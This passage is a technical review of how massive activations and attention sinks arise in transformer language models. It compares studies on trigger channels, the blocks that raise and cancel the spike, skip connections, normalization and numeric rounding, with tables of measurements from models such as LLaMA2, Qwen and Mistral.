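If the spike depends on self-attention rather than position, a later token should also spike when its attention output matches what it would get at the beginning. This can happen in a long run of one repeated word. In the first layer, every copy has the same value vector, so a weighted average of the copies is that same vector. As the run grows, the preceding text's share of attention shrinks toward zero. Yona and colleagues prove that the last copy's representation converges to that of the same word on its own.

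The effect appeared in real models, where rows of repeated words grew to about the size of the row at the BOS token. This took about 450 repeats in Llama-7B, 1,000 in LLaMA2-7B, 1,200 in Mistral-7B-Instruct and 4,000 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The units responsible include those that feed known super weights. Setting the responsible units to zero shrank the rows at both the BOS token and the repeated words.

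In LLaMA2-7B, however, repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" produced no sink. The proof concerns the limit of infinitely many repeats, so it does not rule this out. Attention heads that give much more weight to other tokens might keep attending to the few words before the run for many more repeats than the test used.

GPT-2 models reach the same outcome differently. They add a learned position vector to each token's embedding, so repeated words have different input vectors. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT2-XL still concentrates attention on the first token when every word in the text is the same. Swapping the first position vector with that of position $t$ moved this attention sink to the $t$-th token. The position vector therefore seems to mark the first token in that model.

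Mistral-7B-v0.3 depends on the BOS token. Peng and colleagues measured how often attention heads from the third layer on give the first token more than 30 percent of their attention. Removing the BOS token barely changed the rate in Llama-3.1-8B, from 95.39 percent to 95.35, but in Mistral the rate fell from 87.91 percent to 1.92. The first token can attend only to itself with or without BOS, so this is evidently not enough to draw heavy attention in every model. Peng and colleagues attribute Mistral's drop to training with a sliding attention window, where later tokens soon can no longer attend directly to the first, but they do not test that explanation.

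### Full stops and line breaks

A full stop in the middle of a text can resemble a first token, even though a first token can attend only to itself and the full stop can attend to everything before it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trace this resemblance to the learned gain in RMSNorm. The embeddings of delimiters point in nearly the same direction as the vector of gains, so their large entries tend to be multiplied by large gains, and their normalized vectors are longer than those of other tokens. In the early layers, this leads many heads to give most of a delimiter's attention to the delimiter itself, whatever came before. Its attention output is then close to a first token's, and the same matrix steers it toward the trigger direction.

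The main text of the paper gives no numbers for these steps, and the account does not explain why only the first full stop spikes in LLaMA2-7B. If a full stop attends to itself regardless of context, every full stop should spike. A later full stop could also attend to the earlier one, but that does not obviously explain the difference. Identical tokens have identical value vectors in the first layer, so attending to either full stop would give the same output.

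A token can also receive a lot of attention without setting off a super activation. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found that what it calls boundary tokens receive 1.4 to 1.7 times as much attention per occurrence as content words, but their values in the massive-activation channels are not unusual.

The wording of the sentence seems to matter little. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) tests OLMo, which was trained without a BOS token. After the experimenters shuffled the sentences "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", many heads at layer 24 still split their attention between the first token and the first delimiter. The paper attributes the sink at the first token to position encoding, but the causal mask would be enough to produce it.

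No comparable account exists for words such as "and" and "of" in Mixtral, or for a "2" that spikes only in dates. The dependence on context suggests that something in the earlier text helps align those tokens with the trigger direction.

### A single input channel

The gain also affects the block that creates the spike. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3-4B, where the massive activation appears at layer 7. Before that layer, the first token's normalized row is about as long as those of other tokens. At layer 7, the first token's row entering the feed-forward block is much longer than the others, because more of its size lies in channels with large gains. When Shi and colleagues removed this normalization step, the massive activation still appeared but was much smaller.

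Mao and colleagues trace the trigger to one input channel. They ran LLaMA-3.2-1B, which has 2,048 channels, on five sequences of five random tokens each, without a BOS token. In the sequence they show in detail, the first token is the Czech word "stejně". Its row enters the step-up block with a value of 8.8 in channel 894 and values below 2 in magnitude in every other channel. The other four tokens have values between −0.8 and 1.0 in channel 894. They call channel 894 the massive activation gating channel.

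To test whether this channel causes the spike, researchers fed the block random vectors drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution, after swapping the largest value in each vector into channel 894. The output had massive activations, even though the input didn't come from real text. Swapping the largest value into channel 0 or channel 1742 did not produce them. With more extreme distributions, the largest output rose from about 40 to about 400. If the output grows with the square of the input, this tenfold rise requires the value in channel 894 to grow only about 3.2 times.

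Their theorem explains why a square appears. Suppose that input channel $i$ has the value $x$ and all the other channels stay fixed. As $x$ grows, the fixed channels matter less and less, and the output of the block approaches $x^2$ times a constant vector:

$$y = x^2\, y^* + o(x^2), \qquad y^* = \sum_j \alpha_j\, \omega_j$$

The term $o(x^2)$ stands for everything that grows more slowly than $x^2$. The vector $\omega_j$ is column $j$ of the down-projection scaled to length 1, and its coefficient is

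$$\alpha_j = \begin{cases} g_{ji}\,u_{ji}\,\lVert W_{\text{down}}^{(:,j)}\rVert & \text{if } g_{ji} > 0\\ 0 & \text{if } g_{ji} \le 0\end{cases}$$

where $g_{ji}$ and $u_{ji}$ are the gate and up weights from input channel $i$ to unit $j$. (The theorem as printed has a single weight where the length of the whole column belongs, but the last step of the proof has it right.)

In a single unit, the gate value is $g_{ji}x$ plus a constant. As $x$ grows, SiLU passes this value on if $g_{ji}$ is positive and switches the unit off if it is negative. The up value also grows in proportion to $x$, so when $g_{ji}$ is positive, the product of the two grows with $x^2$. In models where the trigger is a large negative value, $g_{ji}$ must be negative instead.

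The output resembles a massive activation only if the mix of columns that forms it does. Mao and colleagues scored all 2,048 input channels by how strongly their coefficients concentrate on a few columns. The maximum score, 9.011, would mean that a channel uses a single column. Channel 894 scores highest, at 9.009, compared with an average of 2.908. Its coefficients concentrate almost entirely on column 1417, this model's one dominant column, whose largest entries are in the channels with massive activations.

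The massive activations in this model reach about 400. Dividing 400 by $8.8^2$ gives a factor of about 5.2, so a token with a value of 1.0 in channel 894 would have an activation of about 5. This estimate is rough because the theorem describes large values of $x$, and the other channels still affect the result when $x$ is small.

### Where the explanations conflict

Mao and colleagues repeated the search in five other models. They also repeated the SiLU test from Sun, Canziani and colleagues, which compares the first token's gate vector before and after SiLU. A cosine similarity and a length ratio of 1 would mean that SiLU leaves the vector unchanged.

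| Model | Trigger channel | Sign of trigger | Dominant columns | Cosine | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 310 | + | 10411, 7890 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 894 | + | 1417 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1395 | − | 5601, 3295, 3750 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| QwQ-32B | 4626 | − | 11696, 1368 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 2 | − | 0, 2 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 717 | + | 2427, 198 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

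They conclude that LLaMA2-7B is the only model in which the near-identity assumption approximately holds, but they give no cut-off for "approximately", and the DeepSeek model comes close. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and QwQ-32B, the assumption clearly fails for the gate vector as a whole.

That failure is weaker evidence against the quadratic account than it seems, because the test covers thousands of units and only one to three of them produce the spike. A low cosine means that SiLU changed much of the gate vector, mainly by removing large negative entries. But the gate values at the units that produce the spike are normally large and positive, and SiLU leaves such values almost unchanged. The theorem of Mao and colleagues relies on the same fact.

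The matrix $U_k$ needs correcting because it includes units that SiLU has switched off. Without those units, the two formulas agree. For a row that lies entirely along input channel $i$, the quadratic form reduces to $x^2$ times the $i$-th diagonal entry of $U_k$, and that entry equals $y^*_k$. The theorem is then a special case of the quadratic form in which the trigger direction lies along a single channel.

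In borderline cases, SiLU's curve matters even at the important units. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* found a few gates close to the bend of the function in an early feed-forward block of Llama-3.2-3B. Small errors in predicting the rows of common grammatical words pushed these gates across the bend, and the resulting errors were concentrated in the massive-activation channels. The paper found this in only one model, and these words are not first tokens.

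A more substantial disagreement is whether one channel or a direction spread over many channels controls the spike. The random-vector test shows that a large value in channel 894 is enough to produce the spike, but not that the spike depends on that value in real text. Another experiment by Mao and colleagues suggests that the spike does not depend entirely on it. They ran LLaMA-3.2-1B on ten ordinary sentences and overwrote channel 894 at the first token with a range of values. The first token normally receives 89 percent of the attention in the next layer. This share did not change when they set the channel to 0 or −2.5, and dropped to about 46 percent only at −7.5 and below.

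If channel 894 alone controlled the spike, setting it to zero should have removed the spike and probably the sink too. The sink survived, possibly because the massive activation shrank a great deal but stayed large enough to attract attention. In that case, other channels must still have been driving the unit. If the sink disappears when the gate closes, those channels together push the gate at least as hard as a value of 2.5 in channel 894 would. On that estimate, they supply at least a fifth of the total push at an ordinary first token. Channel 894 would then be the largest component of the trigger direction, but not the only one.

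The evidence from the other five models is more limited, because Mao and colleagues report the swap and overwriting experiments only for LLaMA-3.2-1B. For the other models, they chose the channel in which the inputs of the first and second tokens differ most, then checked that its coefficients pick out suitable columns. In QwQ-32B, several of the channels that differed most already carried massive activations, so they took the first of the top ten that did not.

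A simple check on LLaMA2-7B, which both papers study, would settle the matter. If a single channel is responsible, the entry for channel 310 in the 4,096-entry trigger direction $s$ should be close to 1 in magnitude. Neither paper reports the value of this entry.

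## How the value is carried from layer to layer

The step-up block adds the massive activation to the residual stream once, early in the network, and skip connections carry it through dozens of later blocks without any of them having to recreate it. The skip connections also carry forward whatever those blocks add, so the value stays constant only if they add very little to its channel.

### One long sum

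Substituting the update rule into itself, block after block, turns the stream at any depth into a single sum, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues write as

$$H_{i+1} = H_1 + \sum_{j=1}^{i} F_j(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(H_j))$$

where $H_1$ is the table of embeddings. Every block's output enters the sum at full size, however many blocks follow. Nothing fades with depth, and no block can overwrite an entry. The only way to remove a value is to add its negative.

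Consider a single entry, the spike channel at a spike token. Let $e$ be its value just before the step-up block, which is block $u$, and let $s$ be the amount that the step-up block adds. If each later block $j$ adds $f_j$, the value after block $i$ is

$$v_i = e + s + \sum_{j=u+1}^{i} f_j$$

In LLaMA2-7B, $e$ is ordinary and $s$ is about 2,500. The step-up block is block 4 and the block that removes the value is block 62, so 57 blocks lie between them. If each of these 57 blocks increased the value by 25, or 1 percent of the spike, the increases would total 1,425 and the value would end up near 3,900. The skip connections would preserve that growth just as they preserve a constant.

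The total depends on the size of the additions and their signs. If the signs are random, the typical total is $\sqrt{57}$, or about 7.5, times the size of one addition.

| Size of each addition | Total if all have the same sign | Typical total if signs are random |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1,425 (57% of the spike) | 189 (7.5%) |
| 2.5 | 142.5 (5.7%) | 19 (0.8%) |

Shi and colleagues removed the feed-forward block at layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, where the model's massive activation normally arises. A large value still appeared at the first token in the intermediate layers, but it gradually vanished in deeper ones. Skip connections don't shrink values, so later blocks must have added amounts of the opposite sign. Shi and colleagues conclude that the layer 7 block sustains the activation as well as generating it. But the block runs only once per token, so it can affect later layers only through what it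 adds to the residual stream.

### Why the blocks in between add so little

Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured each block's output before it is added to the residual stream. The intermediate blocks' contributions to the spike channels were typically two to three orders of magnitude smaller than the massive activations, or roughly 2.5 to 25 per block for a spike of 2,500. They do not report the signs or totals of these contributions, so this range alone is compatible with every case in the table above.

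Normalization is part of the reason the spike does not compound from block to block. If each block received the raw stream and added 1 percent of the spike back to the same channel, a larger spike would produce larger additions, and the spike would grow by a factor of 1.01 per block, or about 1.76 over 57 blocks. RMSNorm prevents this because making the spike larger barely changes the rescaled copy that each block receives. The additions from successive blocks can still accumulate.

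Normalization does not make the additions small, though, since the step-up block receives a normalized row too. The rest of the explanation lies in the weights. The matrix $U_k$ from the quadratic form describes how a feed-forward block writes to channel $k$, and its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) measures its overall strength. A normalized row has length $\sqrt d$, so the quadratic form obeys

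$$|h^\top U_k h| \le d\,\lVert U_k\rVert_F$$

and a small norm means a small output whatever direction the row points in, as long as the approximation behind the quadratic form holds. Sun, Canziani and colleagues calculated the norm for every channel and every feed-forward block in LLaMA2-7B. The spike channels have exceptionally large norms, but only in the step-up and step-down blocks. The feed-forward blocks in between have no strong amplifier for those channels.

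This calculation does not cover attention blocks. At the first token, an attention block multiplies the normalized row by a fixed matrix, and nothing in the architecture forces the result to be small in the spike channels. In several models, a late attention block writes a very large value there. The middle layers of these models therefore write little to the spike channels because of training, which could have produced a different result.

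### Rise, plateau and fall

Sun and colleagues measured the plateau on 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens. After every layer, they recorded the three largest magnitudes and the median of the hidden state, then averaged over the sequences. In LLaMA2-7B, the massive activations appear in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. They appear just as abruptly in LLaMA2-13B.

Sun and colleagues checked whether the largest values stay in the same position, since a flat curve of maximum values could hide one entry shrinking while another grows. In the three models they examined most closely, each of the top three values stayed at the same token and channel through most of the middle layers. They saw the same general pattern in the LLaMA, Mistral, MPT, Falcon, OPT and GPT-2 families. They describe the values as "largely constant" in the middle layers and report that they start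 to shrink in the last few.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues repeated the measurement after every block instead of every layer, which separates the effect of attention from that of feed-forward. They describe the curve as a rise, a plateau and a fall, and identify the blocks that cause the rise and the fall. In their numbering, odd-numbered blocks are attention and even-numbered blocks are feed-forward.

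| Model | Blocks | Step-up | Step-down | Blocks in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 64 | 4 | 62 | 57 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 | 69 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64 | 4 | 64 | 59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 | 79 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 | 55 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80 | 14 | 79 | 64 |

The last column gives the number of blocks between the last step-up block and the first step-down block. The step-up entry for Llama 3 8B follows Oh and colleagues, who traced the large values to the feed-forward block of the second layer.

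The plateau spans 76 to 92 percent of the blocks in these models. In LLaMA2-7B, the value falls at block 62, which is the feed-forward half of layer 31. Layer 30 therefore produces the last layer output before the fall, which matches where Sun and colleagues placed the end of the plateau.

Shi and colleagues instead measured the length of the first token's whole row. In Qwen3-4B this length jumps at layer 7 and stays stable through the middle layers, for inputs from about 10 to more than 1,000 tokens. The massive activations make up nearly all of the length, so a stable length implies that they are roughly stable too.

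Their list of starting layers matches the table for Qwen3-8B (layer 7, which contains block 14) and Qwen2.5-7B (layer 4, which contains block 8). It looks doubtful for Llama 3.1 8B. They list layer 6 for that model and layer 7 for its instruction-tuned version, but Peng and colleagues found that the first token's row in Llama 3.1 8B already points in a nearly fixed direction after two layers, and fine-tuning does not usually move these values.

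### Cancellation

Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the step-down blocks write values about as large as the spike but opposite in sign. In LLaMA2-7B, the feed-forward step-down block has the same kind of strong quadratic form as the step-up block.

Without cancellation, the spike would reach the final RMSNorm, just before the model turns each row into a prediction. In LLaMA2-7B, the first token's two massive activations have magnitudes of about 2,557 and 1,507, which give its row a length of about 2,970. RMSNorm would divide the row by its root mean square, 46, shrinking an ordinary entry of 1 to 0.02. The prediction at that token would then depend almost entirely on two channels whose values are nearly the same in every text.

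*Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (Raman, Sharma and Zhang, 2025) lists early and late values for five models. For LLaMA-3.2-3B, the early magnitudes match the down-projection outputs in the paper's appendix, so the listed values are most likely what the blocks add to the residual stream, not the stream's total. The last column is the sum of each row.

| Model | Channel | Early value | Late values | Sum |
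|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-13B | 4743 | −1,211.0 | 414.75 and 824.0 | 27.75 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 2100 | −708.0 | 288.25 and 477.0 | 57.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 788 | −300.5 | 299.75 | −0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1384 | −274.75 | 273.5 | −1.25 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 588 | −328.25 | 249.5 | −78.75 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1016 | −303.25 | 262.5 | −40.75 |
| GPT-2 | 1591 | −449.82 | 169.89 and 277.06 | −2.87 |
| GPT-2 | 506 | −388.98 | 159.61 and 243.73 | 14.36 |
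| Qwen2.5-7B | 458 | −9,057.43 | 9,178.38 and 2,688.36 | 2,809.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2570 | −5,757.42 | 4,645.87 and 2,609.71 | 1,498.16 |

If the other blocks added nothing and the cancellation were perfect, every sum would be zero. Llama 3.1 8B comes within half a percent of that. In LLaMA2-13B, the last two layers both contribute to the cancellation, which fits the step-down blocks in the earlier table (block 78 is in layer 39 and block 79 is in layer 40).

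The sums for Qwen2.5-7B are far from zero, but the model has two step-up blocks and the list has only one early value per channel. If the second step-up block added about −2,800 to channel 458 and −1,500 to channel 2570, both sums would be near zero.

Shi and colleagues observed that the model again produces massive activations at the first token in its last two layers. These are probably the negative values that cancel the earlier massive activations, because Qwen3-8B's two step-down blocks are in its last two layers. Shi and colleagues left the question open, but suggested that these layers might have a distinct role, such as consolidating the output.

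The role of attention in the cancellation remains unexplained. Four of the seven models have an attention block among their step-down blocks, and in Qwen3-14B the only step-down block is an attention block. The quadratic mechanism applies to feed-forward blocks, so these attention blocks must produce their large outputs in some other way, presumably through large weights in their value and output matrices.

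A second question is how the step-down block matches the size of the spike, since it receives a normalized row, from which the spike's absolute size has almost disappeared. Suppose the spike channels of a row have a combined length of 2,970 before normalization and the other channels have a combined length of 50. The spike channels then account for 99.97 percent of the row's squared length. If the spike doubled, they would account for 99.99 percent. A block that responds mainly to the spike channels would write nearly the same amount in both cases, so it could cancel only a spike of the usual size.

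That works at the first token, where the spike is usually about the same size. But LLaMA2-7B also has a smaller spike at the first full stop or line break. In the hidden state that Sun and colleagues printed, this spike peaks at 802, compared with 2,622 at the first token. If the step-down block wrote about 2,600 at both tokens, it would overshoot by about 1,800 at the second. The block may avoid this by responding to the ordinary channels, which normalization shrinks only about a third as much at the second token. Measuring the block's output separately at the two tokens would test this explanation.

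### Is it "exactly the same magnitude"?

Yu and colleagues make the strongest claim about the plateau. In the caption of their Llama-7B plot, they write that the super activation persists through the entire model "at exactly the same magnitude" after layer index 2. They repeat the phrase in their introduction and add that this persistence is "uniquely enabled by skip connections".

The words "entire model" conflict with the other papers, which found that the value falls in the last layers. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Sun, Canziani and colleagues included the original Llama-7B in their layer curves, so its last layers could in principle behave differently. But they found the fall in a wide range of other models, including Llama-7B's direct successor, LLaMA2-7B.

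A plot also can't establish that the value stays "exactly" the same. On an axis that runs to 1,000 or more, a 1 percent drift is smaller than the width of most plotted lines. The other papers use weaker terms such as "largely constant" and "stable", and the intermediate blocks' measured contributions are small but not zero.

Comparing two papers gives a rough estimate of the drift in LLaMA2-13B. According to Raman and colleagues, the step-up block writes −1,211.0 and −708.0 to the two spike channels. Sun and colleagues report that the values in the stream average −1,277.5 and −787.8 over 100 sequences, with standard deviations of only 14.6 and 8.0. The values in the stream are therefore about 5 and 11 percent larger in magnitude than what the step-up block wrote.

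If the 69 blocks in the plateau account for all of the difference, each adds about 1 on average, or roughly a thousandth of the spike. That is at the low end of the range that Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured. The estimate is tentative because the two groups used different texts and may have prepared the input differently, and blocks before the step-up may also contribute. Still, it suggests that a value described as "nearly constant" can drift by several percent.

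### Additions that vanish in rounding

Rounding can make a value look more constant from layer to layer than it would in exact arithmetic. Models usually run in FP16 or bfloat16, 16-bit formats that have wider gaps between large numbers than between small ones. FP16 keeps 10 binary digits after the leading 1 and bfloat16 keeps 7, so for a value between $2^n$ and $2^{n+1}$, the gap is $2^{n-10}$ in FP16 and $2^{n-7}$ in bfloat16. The calculations below are derived from these definitions and are not measurements from any of the papers.

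| Size of the value | Gap in FP16 | Gap in bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 256 to 512 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 1,024 to 2,048 | 1 | 8 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 2 | 16 |
| 524,288 to 1,048,576 | out of range | 4,096 |

An addition smaller than half the gap between neighboring storable numbers disappears when the computer rounds the result. Near 2,500, FP16 loses any addition below 1 and bfloat16 loses any below 8. Small additions from many blocks don't accumulate, because the computer rounds after each one. In bfloat16, a value of 2,560 would stay at 2,560 after 57 additions of 7, although the true total would be 2,959. The effect is most extreme in Gemma 3 27B, where Chen and colleagues measured a peak of about 696,000. At that size, bfloat16 loses any addition below 2,048.

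This applies only if the software stores the residual stream itself in 16 bits, as appears to be the case for some published measurements. FP16 can exactly represent all the largest values that Sun and colleagues reported for LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-13B and Mixtral, but bfloat16 cannot represent several of them, such as 2,622.

Rounding cannot explain the whole plateau in that case. Additions of 2.5 to 25 are large enough to change a value of 2,500 in FP16, so the plateau in LLaMA2-7B must depend on additions that are small or that offset one another. In bfloat16, the smaller additions would be rounded away. An average addition of about 1 in LLaMA2-13B would change the value in FP16 but not in bfloat16, where representable values near 1,200 are 8 apart. Running LLaMA2-13B in FP16, bfloat16 and 32-bit precision would show how much of its plateau comes from rounding.

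### Taking the residual path away

Raman and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether skip connections carry the value. They used the usual definition of a massive activation and averaged each experiment over 100 random samples of text. They divided massive activations into "fake" ones (FMAs), which the residual connection has brought from an earlier layer, and "true" ones (TMAs), which a block has newly produced. The names are slightly misleading, because an FMA is just as large as a TMA and later blocks receive it in the same way.

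They report the test for LLaMA-13B and GPT-2 and state that other models behave similarly. With the residual connections in place, massive activations appeared at the input of successive layers. After the intervention, only the TMAs remained. In LLaMA-13B, large values remained at layers 4 and 39, at the same token and channel but with opposite signs, while those at layer 25 disappeared. The results are presented as plots, without a count of the values that disappeared.

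The result fits the account in which the value is written once in an early layer, carried through many layers by the skip connections, and cancelled late in the model. The strength of this evidence depends on what Raman and colleagues removed, which they describe in two ways. In the main text, they describe removing the residual connections around both attention and feed-forward blocks throughout the model. In the figure captions, they describe removing the massive activations from the residual connections, which would leave the ordinary values in place.

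Removing the connections entirely would change far more than the spike. Each block would receive only the previous block's output, without the embedding or any earlier additions. Raman and colleagues do not report how well the altered model predicts text, but it would almost certainly fail. Layer 39's input would be nothing like its normal input, so it would be surprising if the layer still produced its usual large value in the usual channel. Deleting only the massive activations causes a milder version of the same problem, because the spike normally dominates the row that the late layers receive.

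They may simply have run the model normally and recorded each block's output before the addition. Large values would then appear only in the early and late blocks, as in the block outputs that Sun, Canziani and colleagues plotted. In that case, the experiment would confirm where blocks write the large values, but not show how a model behaves without skip connections.

Interventions at the source provide clearer causal evidence. Raman and colleagues also removed the large entries from the intermediate vector just before the down-projection. In layer 2 of LLaMA-3.2-3B, this reduced the largest output of the feed-forward block from 328.25 to 24.1. They report that removing these entries eliminated both TMAs and FMAs. This suggests that the middle layers were not producing their own massive activations, because the FMAs should then have remained. The weight-zeroing experiment by Yu and colleagues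 supports this conclusion, since later layers did not recreate the super activation.

This evidence supports the claim that skip connections carry the value in these models. The word "uniquely" makes the claim stronger, but Yu and colleagues report no experiment that removes the skip connections. Without them, a network could in principle keep a value constant if every block wrote it again. This can be ruled out for LLaMA2-7B because only its step-up and step-down blocks have strong feed-forward amplifiers for the spike channels, and the measured outputs of the blocks in between are small.

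Skip connections alone are also not enough to carry the value unchanged. A post-norm model has them too, but it normalizes the stream after each addition, which rescales the sum. If LLaMA2-7B were post-norm, the limit of 64 on its normalized copy, before the gain, would apply to the stream itself, so a value of 2,500 could not pass unchanged from one block to the next.

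## Why its size barely depends on the input

Yu and colleagues write that the super activation keeps "exactly the same magnitude and position regardless of the prompt". This means that the value appears in the same channel, at the same token, and with the same size for every text. One of these claims can hold without the others. Sun and colleagues also studied vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. In two of these models, CLIP and DINOv2, massive activations appear in fixed channels and keep nearly the same values over 1,000 images, but the patches that carry them differ from image to image.

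### Channel, sign and ratio

The safest claim is that the channel stays the same across inputs. The driving unit's column in the down-projection fixes both the channels and the signs, so the text can change a value's size but not its channel or sign. Sun and colleagues and Raman and colleagues tested LLaMA2-13B on different texts, and both groups found that the two largest values were in channels 4743 and 2100 and were negative.

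If one column produces both values, their ratio should be fixed too. Sun, Canziani and colleagues list "almost fixed" ratios among the recurring properties of massive activations, and the published magnitudes mostly agree:

| Model | Measurement | Larger value | Smaller value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Average over 100 texts | 2,556.8 | 1,507.0 | 1.70 |
| LLaMA2-7B | One text, first token | 2,622.0 | 1,547.0 | 1.69 |
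| LLaMA2-7B | One text, first full stop or line break | 802.0 | 477.3 | 1.68 |
| LLaMA2-13B | Average over 100 texts | 1,277.5 | 787.8 | 1.62 |
| LLaMA2-13B | One text, first token | 1,264.0 | 781.0 | 1.62 |
| LLaMA2-13B | Step-up block's output | 1,211.0 | 708.0 | 1.71 |

The last row comes from Raman and colleagues, and the others come from Sun and colleagues. Only the last row leaves out what other blocks add to the stream, which could explain why its ratio differs.

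The third row shows that a fixed ratio does not imply a fixed size. The spike at the full stop or line break has the same proportions as the one at the first token but is less than a third as large.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues also found that the rows of spike tokens in LLaMA2-7B have cosine similarities close to 1 with each other after the step-up block. This is weak evidence about size, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on length. It is also not very sensitive to changes in the ratio between the two channels. If the channels varied independently by 5.5 percent each, the rows of two spike tokens would still typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.999.

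### How much the size varies

Sun and colleagues ran LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B on 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens and recorded the mean and standard deviation of the two largest activations. For comparison, they recorded the same statistics at three positions with more ordinary values, chosen by their average magnitude.

| Activation | LLaMA2-7B | Spread as share of mean | LLaMA2-13B | Spread as share of mean |
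|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 2,556.8 ± 141.0 | 5.5% | −1,277.5 ± 14.6 | 1.1% |
| Second largest | −1,507.0 ± 83.0 | 5.5% | −787.8 ± 8.0 | 1.0% |
| Top 1% | −0.14 ± 0.6 | 430% | 0.9 ± 0.7 | 78% |
| Top 10% | 0.0 ± 0.5 | mean is zero | −0.3 ± 0.8 | 270% |
| Median | 0.2 ± 0.3 | 150% | −0.3 ± 0.6 | 200% |

The massive activations vary by a few percent of their mean, while the spread of the ordinary activations exceeds their mean in five of the six cases. The two largest values also have the same relative spread in LLaMA2-7B, which is again consistent with a single unit driving both.

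"Constant" is only true in relative terms, however. A standard deviation of 141 is more than 200 times that of an ordinary entry. It also rules out "exactly the same magnitude" for this model, at least when the first word of the prompt can vary. (The caption of the published table calls the second number a variance, but the text calls it a standard deviation. If the caption were right, the spread in LLaMA2-7B would be only about 12, or half a percent.)

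The comparison with ordinary activations probably exaggerates the contrast. The massive activations in the table are at the first token, which has no earlier context. Nearly all positions in a 4,096-token hidden state belong to later tokens, where both the word and its context differ between sequences. Ordinary channels at the first token would be a fairer baseline, but Sun and colleagues do not report one.

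The table also omits the smaller pair of massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, which appear at the first full stop or line break. How much their size varies from text to text is unknown.

### Replacing the value with its average

If the small variations carried information, removing them should hurt the model. Sun and colleagues tested this by replacing the massive activations with their averages over the 100 sequences. They made the replacement once per run, in the hidden state where the values first appear (layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B and layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B), and let the remaining layers run as usual. They measured perplexity on three text datasets and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests.

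| Model | Massive activations | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Original | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Original | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

The size of a super activation differs negligibly between inputs. Sun and colleagues conclude that the values are constants, much like the bias term $b$ in a linear layer $y = Wx + b$.

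The test supports only the slightly narrower conclusion that the model doesn't use the variation, because RMSNorm would hide even much larger variation from the later blocks. In the hidden state that Sun and colleagues printed, the two spike channels at the first token have magnitudes of 2,622 and 1,547, which become about 55.1 and 32.5 after normalization and before the learned gain. The much smaller pair of 802 and 477.3 becomes about 55.0 and 32.7. Since a threefold difference in the spike barely changes the normalized values, a 5 percent difference is unlikely to affect the later blocks. The evidence that the variation is small therefore has to come from the table of standard deviations.

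The intervention changed only the values of massive activations, wherever they appeared in each text, so the result also does not show that they appear at the same tokens in every text.

Raman and colleagues ran an experiment with almost the same name as Sun and colleagues' and got the opposite result. When they set the massive activations in the feed-forward output of LLaMA-3.2-3B "to mean", perplexity on WikiText rose from 5.567 to more than 1.1 million. The two results are compatible because Raman and colleagues used the mean of the whole tensor that contains the activation, which is close to zero, whereas Sun and colleagues used the average of that same activation over many texts.

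### What follows from the causal mask alone

For many models, the first token's values have to be the same for every prompt. The first token's row starts as the embedding of the first token $x_1$ and can attend only to itself, and all the other steps work on each row separately. No later token can therefore enter the calculation at any depth, and the row after layer $\ell$ is a function of the first token only:

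$$h_\ell^{(1)} = \phi_\ell(x_1)$$

The function $\phi_\ell$ depends on the weights but not on the rest of the text. If the tokenizer places a BOS token before every prompt, $x_1$ is always the same, and so is every number in the row, apart from tiny rounding differences when the software adds numbers in a different order. This is true of both ordinary and massive activations at that token, so finding the same super activation there across 1,000 prompts only confirms that the causal mask works.

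The sequences behind the figure of 2,556.8 ± 141.0 did not begin with BOS. Sun and colleagues state in an appendix that they turned the BOS option off for all experiments outside that appendix. The spread is consistent with this, since a BOS token would have reduced it to almost nothing. The 5.5 percent spread therefore describes how the value varies across different first tokens.

However, 100 sequences have at most 100 different first tokens, out of the 32,000 in LLaMA2-7B's vocabulary, and probably fewer because common words repeat. Longer sequences would not widen the sample because, by the same argument, two prompts that both begin with "The" have the same massive activations at the first token, whatever comes next. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested every token in the vocabulary in first position and found that nearly all of them produced a spike, but they don't report how large the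 spikes were.

Other claims of constancy need the same check. Raman and colleagues state that the magnitude stays fixed within specific channels whatever the input tokens, and they list averages over 100 text samples for five models. These averages suggest that some of the constancy comes from BOS. An average of 100 different values would usually fall between the numbers that a 16-bit format can store. Yet all 14 averages for the three Llama models are exact FP16 values, such as −300.5, where neighboring FP16 numbers are 0.25 apart. None of the 12 averages for GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B is an exact FP16 value. For example, one is −9,057.43, in a range where neighboring FP16 numbers are 8 apart.

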